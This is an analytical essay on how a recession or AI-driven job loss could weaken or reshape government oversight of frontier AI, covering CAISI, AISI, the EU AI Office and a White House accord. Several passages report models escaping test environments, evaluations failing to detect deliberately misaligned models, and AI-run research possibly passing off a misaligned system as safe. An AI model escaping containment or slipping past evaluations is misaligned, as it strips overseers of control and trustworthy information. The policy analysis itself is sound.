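# Economic crisis and the state's capacity to govern frontier AI

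## What an economic crisis could do to AI oversight

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Government oversight means testing models, inspecting companies, and writing and enforcing rules, in order to learn how dangerous these systems are and make their developers act on the findings. In the United States, testing falls mainly to CAISI, a center in the Commerce Department, and in Britain to the AI Security Institute (AISI). Neither body existed before 2023 or has yet worked through a serious economic crisis.

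An economic crisis can involve a recession, fiscal strain and social unrest, which often occur together. A recession is a broad fall in output and jobs that lasts for months or longer. Fiscal strain is pressure on the government to make cuts because tax revenue has fallen or because spending and borrowing costs have risen. Social unrest means the strikes, protests and riots that hardship can cause.

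AI itself could start a crisis in two main ways. In an investment bust, spending on AI data centers collapses along with the debt behind it. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* warns that revenue from generative AI would have to grow by orders of magnitude within a few years to repay what the companies are borrowing. In a job-loss shock, AI displaces workers quickly while output may go on growing. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has predicted unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within five years, and Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites similar talk from the rest of the industry. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini frightened financial markets with a scenario in which most white-collar employment ends by 2028, but Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* replied that friction and inertia usually hold new technology back. No AI-caused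 recession had happened by December 2026, so the evidence has to come from earlier crises and from how governments handled AI in 2025 and 2026.

### What oversight runs on

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. For AI oversight, it helps to break this into money, expertise, attention and legal authority.

Money pays for testers and the computing time their tests use. Expertise lets testers understand the results, which is getting harder. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Attention is the time of ministers and legislators, and a committee that spends a week on unemployment benefits has less time for an AI bill. Legal authority is the power to compel, for example through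 a statute that lets officials examine a model before its release and stop the release if necessary.

A government can lose one of these and keep the others, or gain one while losing another. For example, a crisis might give officials new legal powers in the same month that it freezes hiring. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) gives a sensible test, which is whether institutions keep functioning when shocks occur.

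### Why the timing matters

A lost year would do more harm in some periods than in others. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes a period when frontier systems are capable enough to radically improve how well people handle the risks of AI, provided that people can get this work out of them. The systems still cannot disempower humanity, given the safeguards around them. Carlsmith calls this period the "AI for AI safety sweet spot"; a plainer name is the safety-research window.

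The idea rests on two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps to build more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can safely use helps them make the next generation safe, judge how risky it is, and hold back development when they need to. Safety depends on the second loop outpacing or restraining the first. Carlsmith sketches a strategy: reach the window, stay in it as long as possible, learn to get useful safety work from the AI systems, and do a great deal of it. Companies under competitive pressure may not show enough restraint to stay in the window or invest enough in the safety work, and a government short of money and attention would be badly placed to make up the difference.

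Carlsmith acknowledges that there may be no window, because systems good enough to help might already be good enough to take over. The window may also close too quickly to be useful, or people may fail to get honest, useful work from the systems while it lasts.

Some evidence suggests that AI can already speed up part of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to correct, such as deception and flattery of the user. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top method also improved behavior on a test the agents had never seen. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven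 faults for which the humans proposed ideas.

The comparison favors the agents because the humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a trial, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues also chose faults that public benchmarks can measure, and much of safety research has no such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) covers this harder-to-measure work and argues that AI-run research could persuade people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no agent sets out to sabotage it. The agents share weights and training data, so they can make the same mistakes, and many agreeing results may be weaker evidence than they appear. Competent outside reviewers are therefore more valuable in the window, and government testers are among the few candidates.

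The window could also be short. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research and development to AI agents inside the companies. By Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude led 26 percent of such work at the company in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still set the broad direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, but Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028. Governments learn about its progress mostly from what the companies choose to publish, and each company uses its own measures. The same report cites estimates that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, a hiring freeze at a testing body from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028 would last through six doublings, and a budget restored in 2029 would come after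 the companies expect handoff to be complete.

An investment bust could soften this. It would weaken the government, but it would probably slow AI developers too, since training needs money and chips. Because the window is a range of capability, slower development might make it last longer. A job-loss shock would not slow developers in this way, because it happens when AI is working well and selling.

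### The drain view

The drain view is the claim that an economic crisis would take away the capacity that oversight needs. As a chain it runs:

1. A crisis lowers tax revenue, or raises public spending and borrowing costs.
2. The government freezes or cuts budgets, and the bodies that oversee AI share in the cuts.
3. Skilled testers leave, and the bodies cannot recruit others at public-sector pay.
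4. Ministers and legislators turn to jobs, banks and public order, and AI legislation waits.
5. Developers go on improving their models, so tests and rules fall behind.
6. Recovery comes too late to make good the loss, because the safety-research window has closed.

Sources disagree about whether an economic crisis caused by AI would strain public finances. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* notes that governments tax wages more heavily and effectively than capital. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, revenue could fall by a double-digit percentage even in a growing economy. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. He expects any massive economic impact from AI to bring massive growth, which he argues could pay for a larger safety net and still shrink the deficit.

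Growth raises government revenue only once tax law covers the new profits, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that making room in the budget for better unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government could become rich in the long run and still cut its AI testing staff in the first two years, which matter most if the window for oversight is short.

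An economic crisis could increase the risks from AI while weakening oversight. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that rapid job loss might worsen other AI risks by leaving more skilled people willing to misuse the technology and by feeding an authoritarian backlash that makes international cooperation harder. They consider these mechanisms plausible and cite research on unemployment and political violence in support, but they give no case of AI causing either effect.

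### The takeover view

The takeover view is the claim that an economic crisis would lead the state to take closer control of AI developers. Its chain is:

1. A crisis puts AI companies at the center of politics, because they are failing or because the public blames them for lost jobs.
2. The government concludes that it cannot leave them to the market.
3. Officials find a legal route: emergency powers (authority that lets an executive act faster or further than usual once a stated condition is met), a purchase of shares, or a new statute.
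4. The state gains a say in what developers build and release, or runs them itself.
5. Officials use that control to find dangers and reduce them.
6. Some of the control outlasts the crisis. This is the ratchet effect, the tendency of state powers and spending to grow in a crisis and shrink only partly afterwards.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that if investors decide the two companies will never earn enough, the government should take them over, run their research as national laboratories and manage their computing like a public utility. The article gives little reason to expect that a government would follow this proposal. *Soft Nationalization*, an online essay, instead counts mass unemployment and inequality among the dangers that would bring American AI companies under government control.

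Politicians have wanted a share of AI companies even without a crisis. CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, which opposes the plan from a free-market position, reports that in June 2026 President Trump expressed sympathy for Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to put half of the major AI companies in public ownership. If a takeover was already under discussion in good times, a crisis might affect only when it happens.

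The second complication is that economic pain alone may not make the government act. In Barak's scenario, job losses sour the public on AI and slow the building of data centers, but the government acts only after terrorists use AI in a significant attack. It then panics and bars the general release of all new models. The most advanced systems keep running inside the companies, for their own research, and in national security work. The state has more control, but fewer outsiders can see what the systems do.

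### Control without expertise, and looser rules

Barak's scenario fits neither view well and points to an outcome that both leave out, in which the state gains authority over frontier AI but loses the people who understand it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that inspecting models before release requires both trusted access to the systems and the technical capacity to assess them. A seizure or an emergency order gives the state access in a day, but it doesn't provide technical skill and may drive skilled staff away. Schneier and Sanders, for example, would bring the companies' pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied staff go elsewhere. Officials would then depend on the remaining staff, or on the AI itself, to tell them whether a model was safe. They also might not put safety first. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector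 AI Coming to an End?* warns that a badly run nationalization would politicize models and protect favored firms.

The other neglected outcome is that a government relaxes its rules to rescue growth. It may have enough money, staff and legal power to enforce them but choose not to, because AI is one of the few industries still investing or because the government holds AI companies' debt and shares, which a collapse would wipe out. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, floated a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure, according to the Open Markets Institute. A government that had guaranteed loans for that investment would have a direct interest in fast releases and high sales. From outside, this outcome can look like the one the drain view describes, because inspections decline in both cases, but more money for the testing body would not fix it.

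### A slower danger: the intelligence curse

A related argument doesn't depend on a crisis. States that live on oil often invest little in their people because their revenue doesn't depend on an educated population, a pattern economists call the resource curse. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Once machines do most of the valuable work and states live on taxes from the companies that own them, governments would no longer need to invest in their populations to stay in power, as TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* puts it.

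*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a fuller mechanism. People keep the economy and the state serving human ends partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because both systems need their labor. Workers have received around 60 percent of American national output for over a century. If AI takes over their work, the influence that comes from labor disappears. People's deliberate influence also weakens, because the owners of AI can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion. Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this has to be abrupt. National income might rise throughout, and people might even live well while their influence shrank.

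In an economic crisis, a government that wants to oversee AI may be unable to. Under the intelligence curse, a government would still be able to oversee AI but would have little reason to do so on its citizens' behalf. A recession also shows up in the statistics within months, alarms voters and eventually ends, whereas gradual disempowerment might never cause a quarter bad enough to prompt a legislature to act or to meet the condition for emergency powers.

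The argument rests on incentives, which do not determine every outcome. Oman and Equatorial Guinea drew similar resource income per person for two decades, but only Oman built a broad public health service. Barak thinks a permanent underclass could not last in a country that stays democratic, because most voters would be in it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that democracy is also at risk. They expect governments to become dependent on AI profits gradually, but a crisis might speed this up. A government that paid for mass unemployment benefits out of AI profits would come to depend on them within a year or two.

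To assess these effects, an analyst first describes current oversight and chooses a type of crisis, since an investment bust and a job-loss shock affect different steps of the two chains. The analyst then estimates how much money, staff and attention the crisis would take from oversight, and asks whether a divided legislature could still act and which emergency powers apply to AI developers. The last steps are to judge whether state control would make AI safer and to prepare oversight before a crisis comes.

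## Taking stock of the oversight that exists now

To estimate how much a crisis would weaken oversight, an analyst needs a dated record of the money, expertise, attention and legal authority that each body overseeing frontier AI had beforehand. The main case is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which was called CAISI until the autumn of 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Britain's AISI and the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, serve as comparisons.

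### Money

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. The center also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computing, to cover fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The appropriation plus half the loan comes to about $15 million for the year. Unless someone replaces the loan money, the center's budget will fall by a third in fiscal year 2027.

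Two published comparisons of American and British funding differ because only one counts the loan. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in summer 2026, includes it and gives AISI "almost six times" the American center's funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, leaves it out and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both imply roughly the same British budget, since six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million. The British government's own figure in 2025 was £66 million a year, or between $85 million and $90 million.

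An analyst should therefore use one American total throughout. The appropriation better measures lasting capacity, and the $15 million better measures what the center could spend in 2026.

### What an adequate center would cost

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has estimated what CAISI would need to do the jobs it already has. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Commerce Secretary's announcement of the center set out those jobs. IFP grouped them into four workstreams and estimated the staff, computing and programs each would require, after talking to members of leading evaluation organizations and comparing staffing at bodies such as AISI.

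| Part of the work | Yearly cost, fully equipped center |
|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring the field and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | about $32 million |
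| **Total** | **up to $84 million** |

A limited center would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, write baseline standards and hold two meetings a year with outsiders. It could do little to guide the collection of intelligence on foreign AI, and it could not build AI incidents into industry standards. CAISSI's $15 million in 2026 was less than even this limited center would cost.

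Most of the cost is staff. IFP starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the regular federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000 a year for each technical employee. IFP then adds 10 percent for further overhead, and to that total adds 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing.

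With those ratios, an analyst can estimate headcount from a budget. Total spending is about $454,000 for each $350,000 employee, so $10 million pays for about 22 people, $15 million for 33, $26 million for 57 and $84 million for 185. A $1 million cut would eliminate about two posts. Actual numbers will differ because the center can borrow staff from other agencies and pays people different amounts.

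The $84 million figure comes from IFP, which wants Congress to spend more on the center, but it is in line with AISI's budget. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the center a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million. IFP also calculates that the center would get $850 million a year if the US government spent the same share of its total budget on testing as the UK government does.

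Two assumptions probably make the estimate too low. First, IFP applies one pay rate to everybody, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers, who would be the hardest staff to keep in a crisis. Second, IFP expects that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update, so engineers can move to other work. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to pick out deliberately misaligned models, which suggests that tests will need major updates sooner. The computing budget may also be tight. At 8 percent, an equipped center would have under $6 million a year for computing, and testing AI agents on tasks that last for days uses a lot of it.

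### Expertise and leadership

Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had not seen. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can assess a model's underlying capabilities. The center also convenes a taskforce on national security testing, which drew on more than 10 agencies that month, according to NIST.

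AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer, which doesn't give either headcount. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because its agreements allow for classified testing and a company could not publish a classified finding.

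The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Burns was gone within days. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns on the fourth day, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that officials acted when they realized Burns had worked there. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department chose somebody else while Burns was still completing the paperwork.

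Chris Fall resigned as the center's director on July 20 after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a Commerce official as saying the appointment was always temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. On November 8, ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent director.

### Publication and independence

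Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. In a June 30 letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the center resume publishing its research. He argued that the center's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them. In August, members of Congress were still asking about the halt.

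The halt may not cover everything. The home page of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. Either the assessment came out before the order took effect, or the order doesn't apply to work on Chinese models. Analysts should count reports on American and foreign models separately, because an administration has an obvious reason to keep publishing the weaknesses of Chinese models.

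The White House has also drawn the center's staff closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Budd wrote to both men, and the Commerce Secretary had invited them in about April to co-manage the center. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with Commerce. In November, ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

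Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings the industry dislikes. Others think a center closer to the president could get more money and attention. They have a point, since the center had been far from the important decisions. Its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models in June. The White House could become better informed while Congress and the public learn less, so the record should list separately what officials can find out and what outsiders can check.

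Senior officials were working on AI after the releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, but they had few prepared people and procedures to draw on. IFP recounts that the White House quickly set up an interagency task force, and that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

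### What each body may compel

CAISSI's money and staff do not give it the power to make a company do anything. Its mandate is to set up voluntary agreements with developers, and no law obliges the companies or other federal agencies to act on its results. The executive order of June 2, 2026 did not change this. It asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require them to (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The order also assigns the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build classified tests of models' hacking ability, so looking only at CAISSI would miss that part of American testing.

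AISI has no regulatory powers either, and it needs companies' consent to test their models. But it has better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre use its findings in their work.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission planned for 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024 and counted more than 125 in 2025.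 Many are lawyers, economists and policy specialists who work on the rest of the Act, so far fewer can test a frontier model.

| Body | Yearly money | Staff | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan | about 22 to 33 by IFP's cost ratios | nothing |
| AISI (UK) | £66 million (2025) | more than three times CAISSI's | nothing |
| EU AI Office | part of the Commission's budget | more than 125 (2025), for the whole Act | documents, access to models, changes, withdrawal, fines |

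In a crisis, a hiring freeze at the EU AI Office would leave the law in place but too few people to enforce it. No law requires companies to cooperate with testing at CAISI and AISI, so a company under financial pressure could withdraw.

### The White House accord

The newest part of American oversight is also voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI arm, xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

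Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks for:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
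3. An independent external auditor or evaluator does its own check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The concern about break-ins arose because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each recently disclosed incidents in which a model got out of its test environment.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes softer language on board review, saying the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

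Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026) also notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Coverage is also incomplete, since Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI but is not among the six signatories.

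The accord's crisis risk should be assessed separately because the companies pay for the auditors. Cuts to public budgets would not affect the auditors, but an investment bust would, because the companies would be looking for costs to cut and no official could order them to keep an auditor.

### Counting the baseline

Much of what the drain view predicts had already happened to CAISSI by the end of 2026. The center had lost two directors and other staff, and had stopped publishing its assessments. No recession or budget emergency caused this. The reported causes are suspicion of Anthropic, rivalry between the White House and Commerce, and the administration's preference for letting the industry police itself.

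Suppose a recession begins in the spring of 2027, and an analyst compares CAISI that summer with CAISI a year earlier. If nothing changes in the meantime, the center will have a third less money, an acting director and few public reports on American models. That comparison would wrongly suggest that the recession caused all of this. A comparison with the last quarter before the downturn would show no loss.

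Comparing the center with its own past can also understate a crisis's effect. The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 asks for $27 million for the center. If Congress grants it and a crisis then forces the figure back down to $15 million, the center will look no poorer than it was in 2026, although the crisis has cost it $12 million a year. The right comparison is with what the center would have had without the crisis. An analyst can estimate this by listing every change already scheduled, such as the end of the loan, continuing the recent trend in staffing and publication, and attributing to the crisis only the difference between that projection and what happens.

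Political trends are hard to project, and an administration could appoint a strong director next month, so a comparison with AISI is a useful second check. If AISI keeps its staff and output through a similar recession while CAISI loses both, American politics is a more likely cause than the economy.

### Four measures to track

An analyst can start the record now, at little cost, and update it every quarter.

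**Posts filled and posts vacant.** The best source is a headcount from the oversight body itself, split into technical and other staff. NIST's careers page for CAISSI, which describes its teams in Washington and San Francisco, is a partial substitute, and the analyst should save a copy each month. A hiring freeze also makes advertised vacancies disappear, so a fall in vacancies is good news only if the headcount has risen. The time without a permanent director is easier to establish. For CAISSI, it had reached 111 days on November 8, 2026.

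One measure of oversight is the **number of days from a model's release to the end of its government test**. The number is negative when the government finishes before the public gets the model, as the American agreements are meant to allow. For an open-weight Chinese model it will nearly always be positive, since testers get the model when everybody else does. A quarterly median is a better summary than an average, which one difficult model can distort. Test dates for American models are often secret, but the documents that companies publish with a release sometimes show whether a government tester had access beforehand.

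NIST keeps a public list of the center's publications, so the reports are easy to count. The count is more informative when compared with the number of evaluations completed, which was more than 40 in May 2026. The difference shows how much the government has learned but not made public.

Findings that developers credit to government testers are the closest available sign that testing changes what companies do. By this measure, AISI was well ahead of CAISI in the summer of 2026. Companies choose which findings to publish, so the measure is better for tracking one body over time than for comparing two.

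Together, the measures help to tell one cause of weaker oversight from another. If a crisis leaves a testing body short of resources, vacancies should rise, tests should take longer, and the number of reports should then fall. If politicians silence the body, reports should stop while staffing and testing speed hold steady. CAISI's record in June 2026 is closer to this second pattern. If a government relaxes its rules to rescue growth, staffing, testing speed and the number of reports might not change. Testers would keep finding problems, but companies would release the models without fixing them.

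## Deciding which kind of crisis to assess

The effect of an economic crisis on AI oversight depends on the kind of crisis, because two crises that eliminate the same number of jobs can have opposite effects on AI developers. An investment bust would leave developers short of money, while a job-loss shock would make them richer. A recession that begins with an oil shock may have little to do with AI companies.

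The analyst should first choose which kind of crisis to assess, then trace how it affects jobs, tax revenue, public anger, and the wealth and bargaining power of AI developers. Bargaining power means a company's ability to get what it wants from a government, or refuse what the government wants, because the government needs something from it. This power matters most where testing is voluntary, as in the United States and Britain.

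### An investment bust

The five biggest builders of data centers, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, planned about $700 billion of capital spending for 2026. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *After the AI Crash*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, that this is a larger share of national output than the Apollo program or the interstate highways took at their peak. Analysts at J.P. Morgan expect $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years and estimate that the industry would need revenue of $650 billion a year to justify it. Bain puts the necessary revenue at $2 trillion.

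Revenue was far below that in 2025, when OpenAI earned $13 billion and Anthropic $4 billion. But by July 2026 the two companies had reached $100 billion in combined annualized revenue, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. J.P. Morgan's figure for the revenue the industry needs was nearly 40 times what the two companies earned in 2025, and is between six and seven times their annualized revenue in July 2026. Other companies' AI sales narrow the gap further. A bust looks less certain than it did when Ramzanali wrote in March.

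Debt could make disappointing returns on AI investment dangerous. If a company builds too much with its own profits, its shareholders bear the loss, but if it borrows the money, it may fail to repay its lenders. In March, the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) noted that borrowing was funding a rising share of this investment. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others.

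The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 figure (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. In a typical off-balance-sheet deal, a separate company borrows to build a data center, and the hyperscaler promises to lease the building or guarantees the loan. The debt does not appear in the hyperscaler's accounts, so other lenders cannot easily tell how much it would owe if AI revenue fell short.

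Financing is circular when a chipmaker buys shares in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. This makes both companies look healthier. But if the developer falters, the chipmaker loses a customer and its shares in the developer lose value at the same time. Ramzanali warns that the largest AI, cloud and chip companies all own parts of one another, so a small problem at one could quickly spread to the rest.

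A bust could start with disappointing returns, late profits or weakening public trust, according to the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, in EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Public trust links the economy to safety, because a serious AI accident could frighten the public and investors together. A government might then face the accident and the crash in the same month.

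Ramzanali separates a bust that mostly stays inside the industry from a crash of the whole economy. In the milder version, hyperscalers stop building, lay off staff and cut spending that won't bring in money soon, including research. Safety research would be an obvious candidate for cuts. Construction firms and small companies that rent out computing power fail. After the dot-com crash of 2000, about 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs, the Nasdaq share index fell by 80 percent, and a recession began in March 2001.

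In the worse version, losses reach pension funds and life insurers, which have lent to data center projects through private credit, meaning loans from investment firms instead of banks. Lenders then cut back on loans across the economy. Ramzanali compares this to 2008, when nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs. The paper also cites an estimate that AI-related investment accounted for over 90 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. That figure probably overstates how much growth would be lost if the investment stopped, since much of the spending goes to imported chips, whose production counts toward other countries' output.

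**Tax revenue** falls in both versions because profits, wages and gains on shares all shrink, and governments have little room to borrow. The Bank of England reports that public debt worldwide is still rising faster than output, which leaves governments less able to respond to shocks, and that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. It also warns that in a severe shock, investors with losses on shares might have to sell government bonds to repay their own loans. That would raise a government's borrowing costs just as its revenue was falling. Britain could suffer this even though the crash began in American companies, and AISI depends on the British budget.

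An AI crash would probably make the public angry at AI companies and their financiers, since many households would lose retirement savings. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a crash as large as the dot-com one could destroy over $20 trillion of American household wealth. Any rescue with public money would add to the anger.

All frontier developers would lose wealth in a bust, but some would lose more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors to pay for new computing power, while Google DeepMind has a parent company with large profits from advertising. A bust might therefore leave fewer frontier developers, and the survivors might be the ones that least need the government. The bust could weaken or strengthen a developer's bargaining power, because a company that is short of cash has to accept conditions, but one that owes money to much of the financial system can frighten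 ministers by threatening to fail.

Share prices alone are a poor sign that a bust has begun. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November 2026, but the effect on other markets was limited and prices then partly recovered. Stronger signs are lenders refusing to renew loans and builders leaving data centers half-finished.

### A job-loss shock

Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has explained why this case differs from a normal recession. In an ordinary downturn, people and firms spend less, which leaves companies with idle workers and machines, or what economists call slack. The Federal Reserve cuts interest rates, borrowing gets cheaper, spending recovers, and companies hire again.

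Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel*, argues that lower interest rates might not remedy unemployment caused by AI. Rising productivity could keep growth strong, and the extra unemployment might not be a sign of slack. Suppose an insurer replaces a thousand claims clerks with AI and handles the same number of claims. Lower rates might help it sell more policies, but the AI would handle those claims too. Lower rates would also increase demand in industries already short of workers, such as electrical contracting, where they would mostly raise prices. The central bank would have to choose between more unemployment and more inflation.

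Cook thinks education, workforce and other non-monetary policies may be better suited to the problem. Congress and the states are responsible for most of those policies. A job-loss shock would therefore require more work from legislators than a normal recession of the same size, because the central bank could do less to help.

In February 2026, demand had fallen for some workers, most notably coders, and unemployment among recent graduates had risen. But overall unemployment was 4.3 percent, and Cook cautioned that it was too soon to see effects in the economy as a whole. Cook also expects new occupations to appear, though perhaps only after the old ones have gone.

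### The scenarios of early 2026 and their critics

A more alarming version reached the public that same month. The AI executive Matt Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic, in an essay that drew 85 million views. Citrini then published its scenario of a white-collar collapse, which *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes. In this scenario, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Output keeps growing, but the income goes to the owners of computing power, who do not spend it in the shops. Citrini calls this "ghost GDP". Formerly well-paid workers default on their mortgages, unemployment passes 10 percent, shares fall 38 percent, and prices begin to drop.

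Citrini presented the piece as speculation, but the Dow Jones fell by more than 800 points, or 1.66 percent, on the Monday after it appeared. That Thursday Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, announced it would cut about 40 percent of its staff and said that AI tools had changed how to run a company. Block's shares rose nearly 14 percent the next day. That rise is better evidence of who would gain from a job-loss shock than the fall in the Dow.

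Economists objected to the scenario. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, pointed out that demand for software engineers had risen 11 percent over the year, while the scenario implied a fall. It added that shortages of energy and computing power would slow the spread of AI, and that past productivity gains had lowered costs and raised real incomes. Bank of America's Claudio Irigoyen attributed the market's fall to too many investors holding the same positions, and compared it to a bank run started by a false rumor. Goldman Sachs still thought a gradual transition was most likely, but acknowledged that the effects might come earlier than it had forecast.

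The figure on software engineers seems to conflict with Cook's remark about coders, made in the same week. Both can be true if companies want fewer people to write routine code and more to design and check systems. Either way, one occupation is weak evidence about the whole economy.

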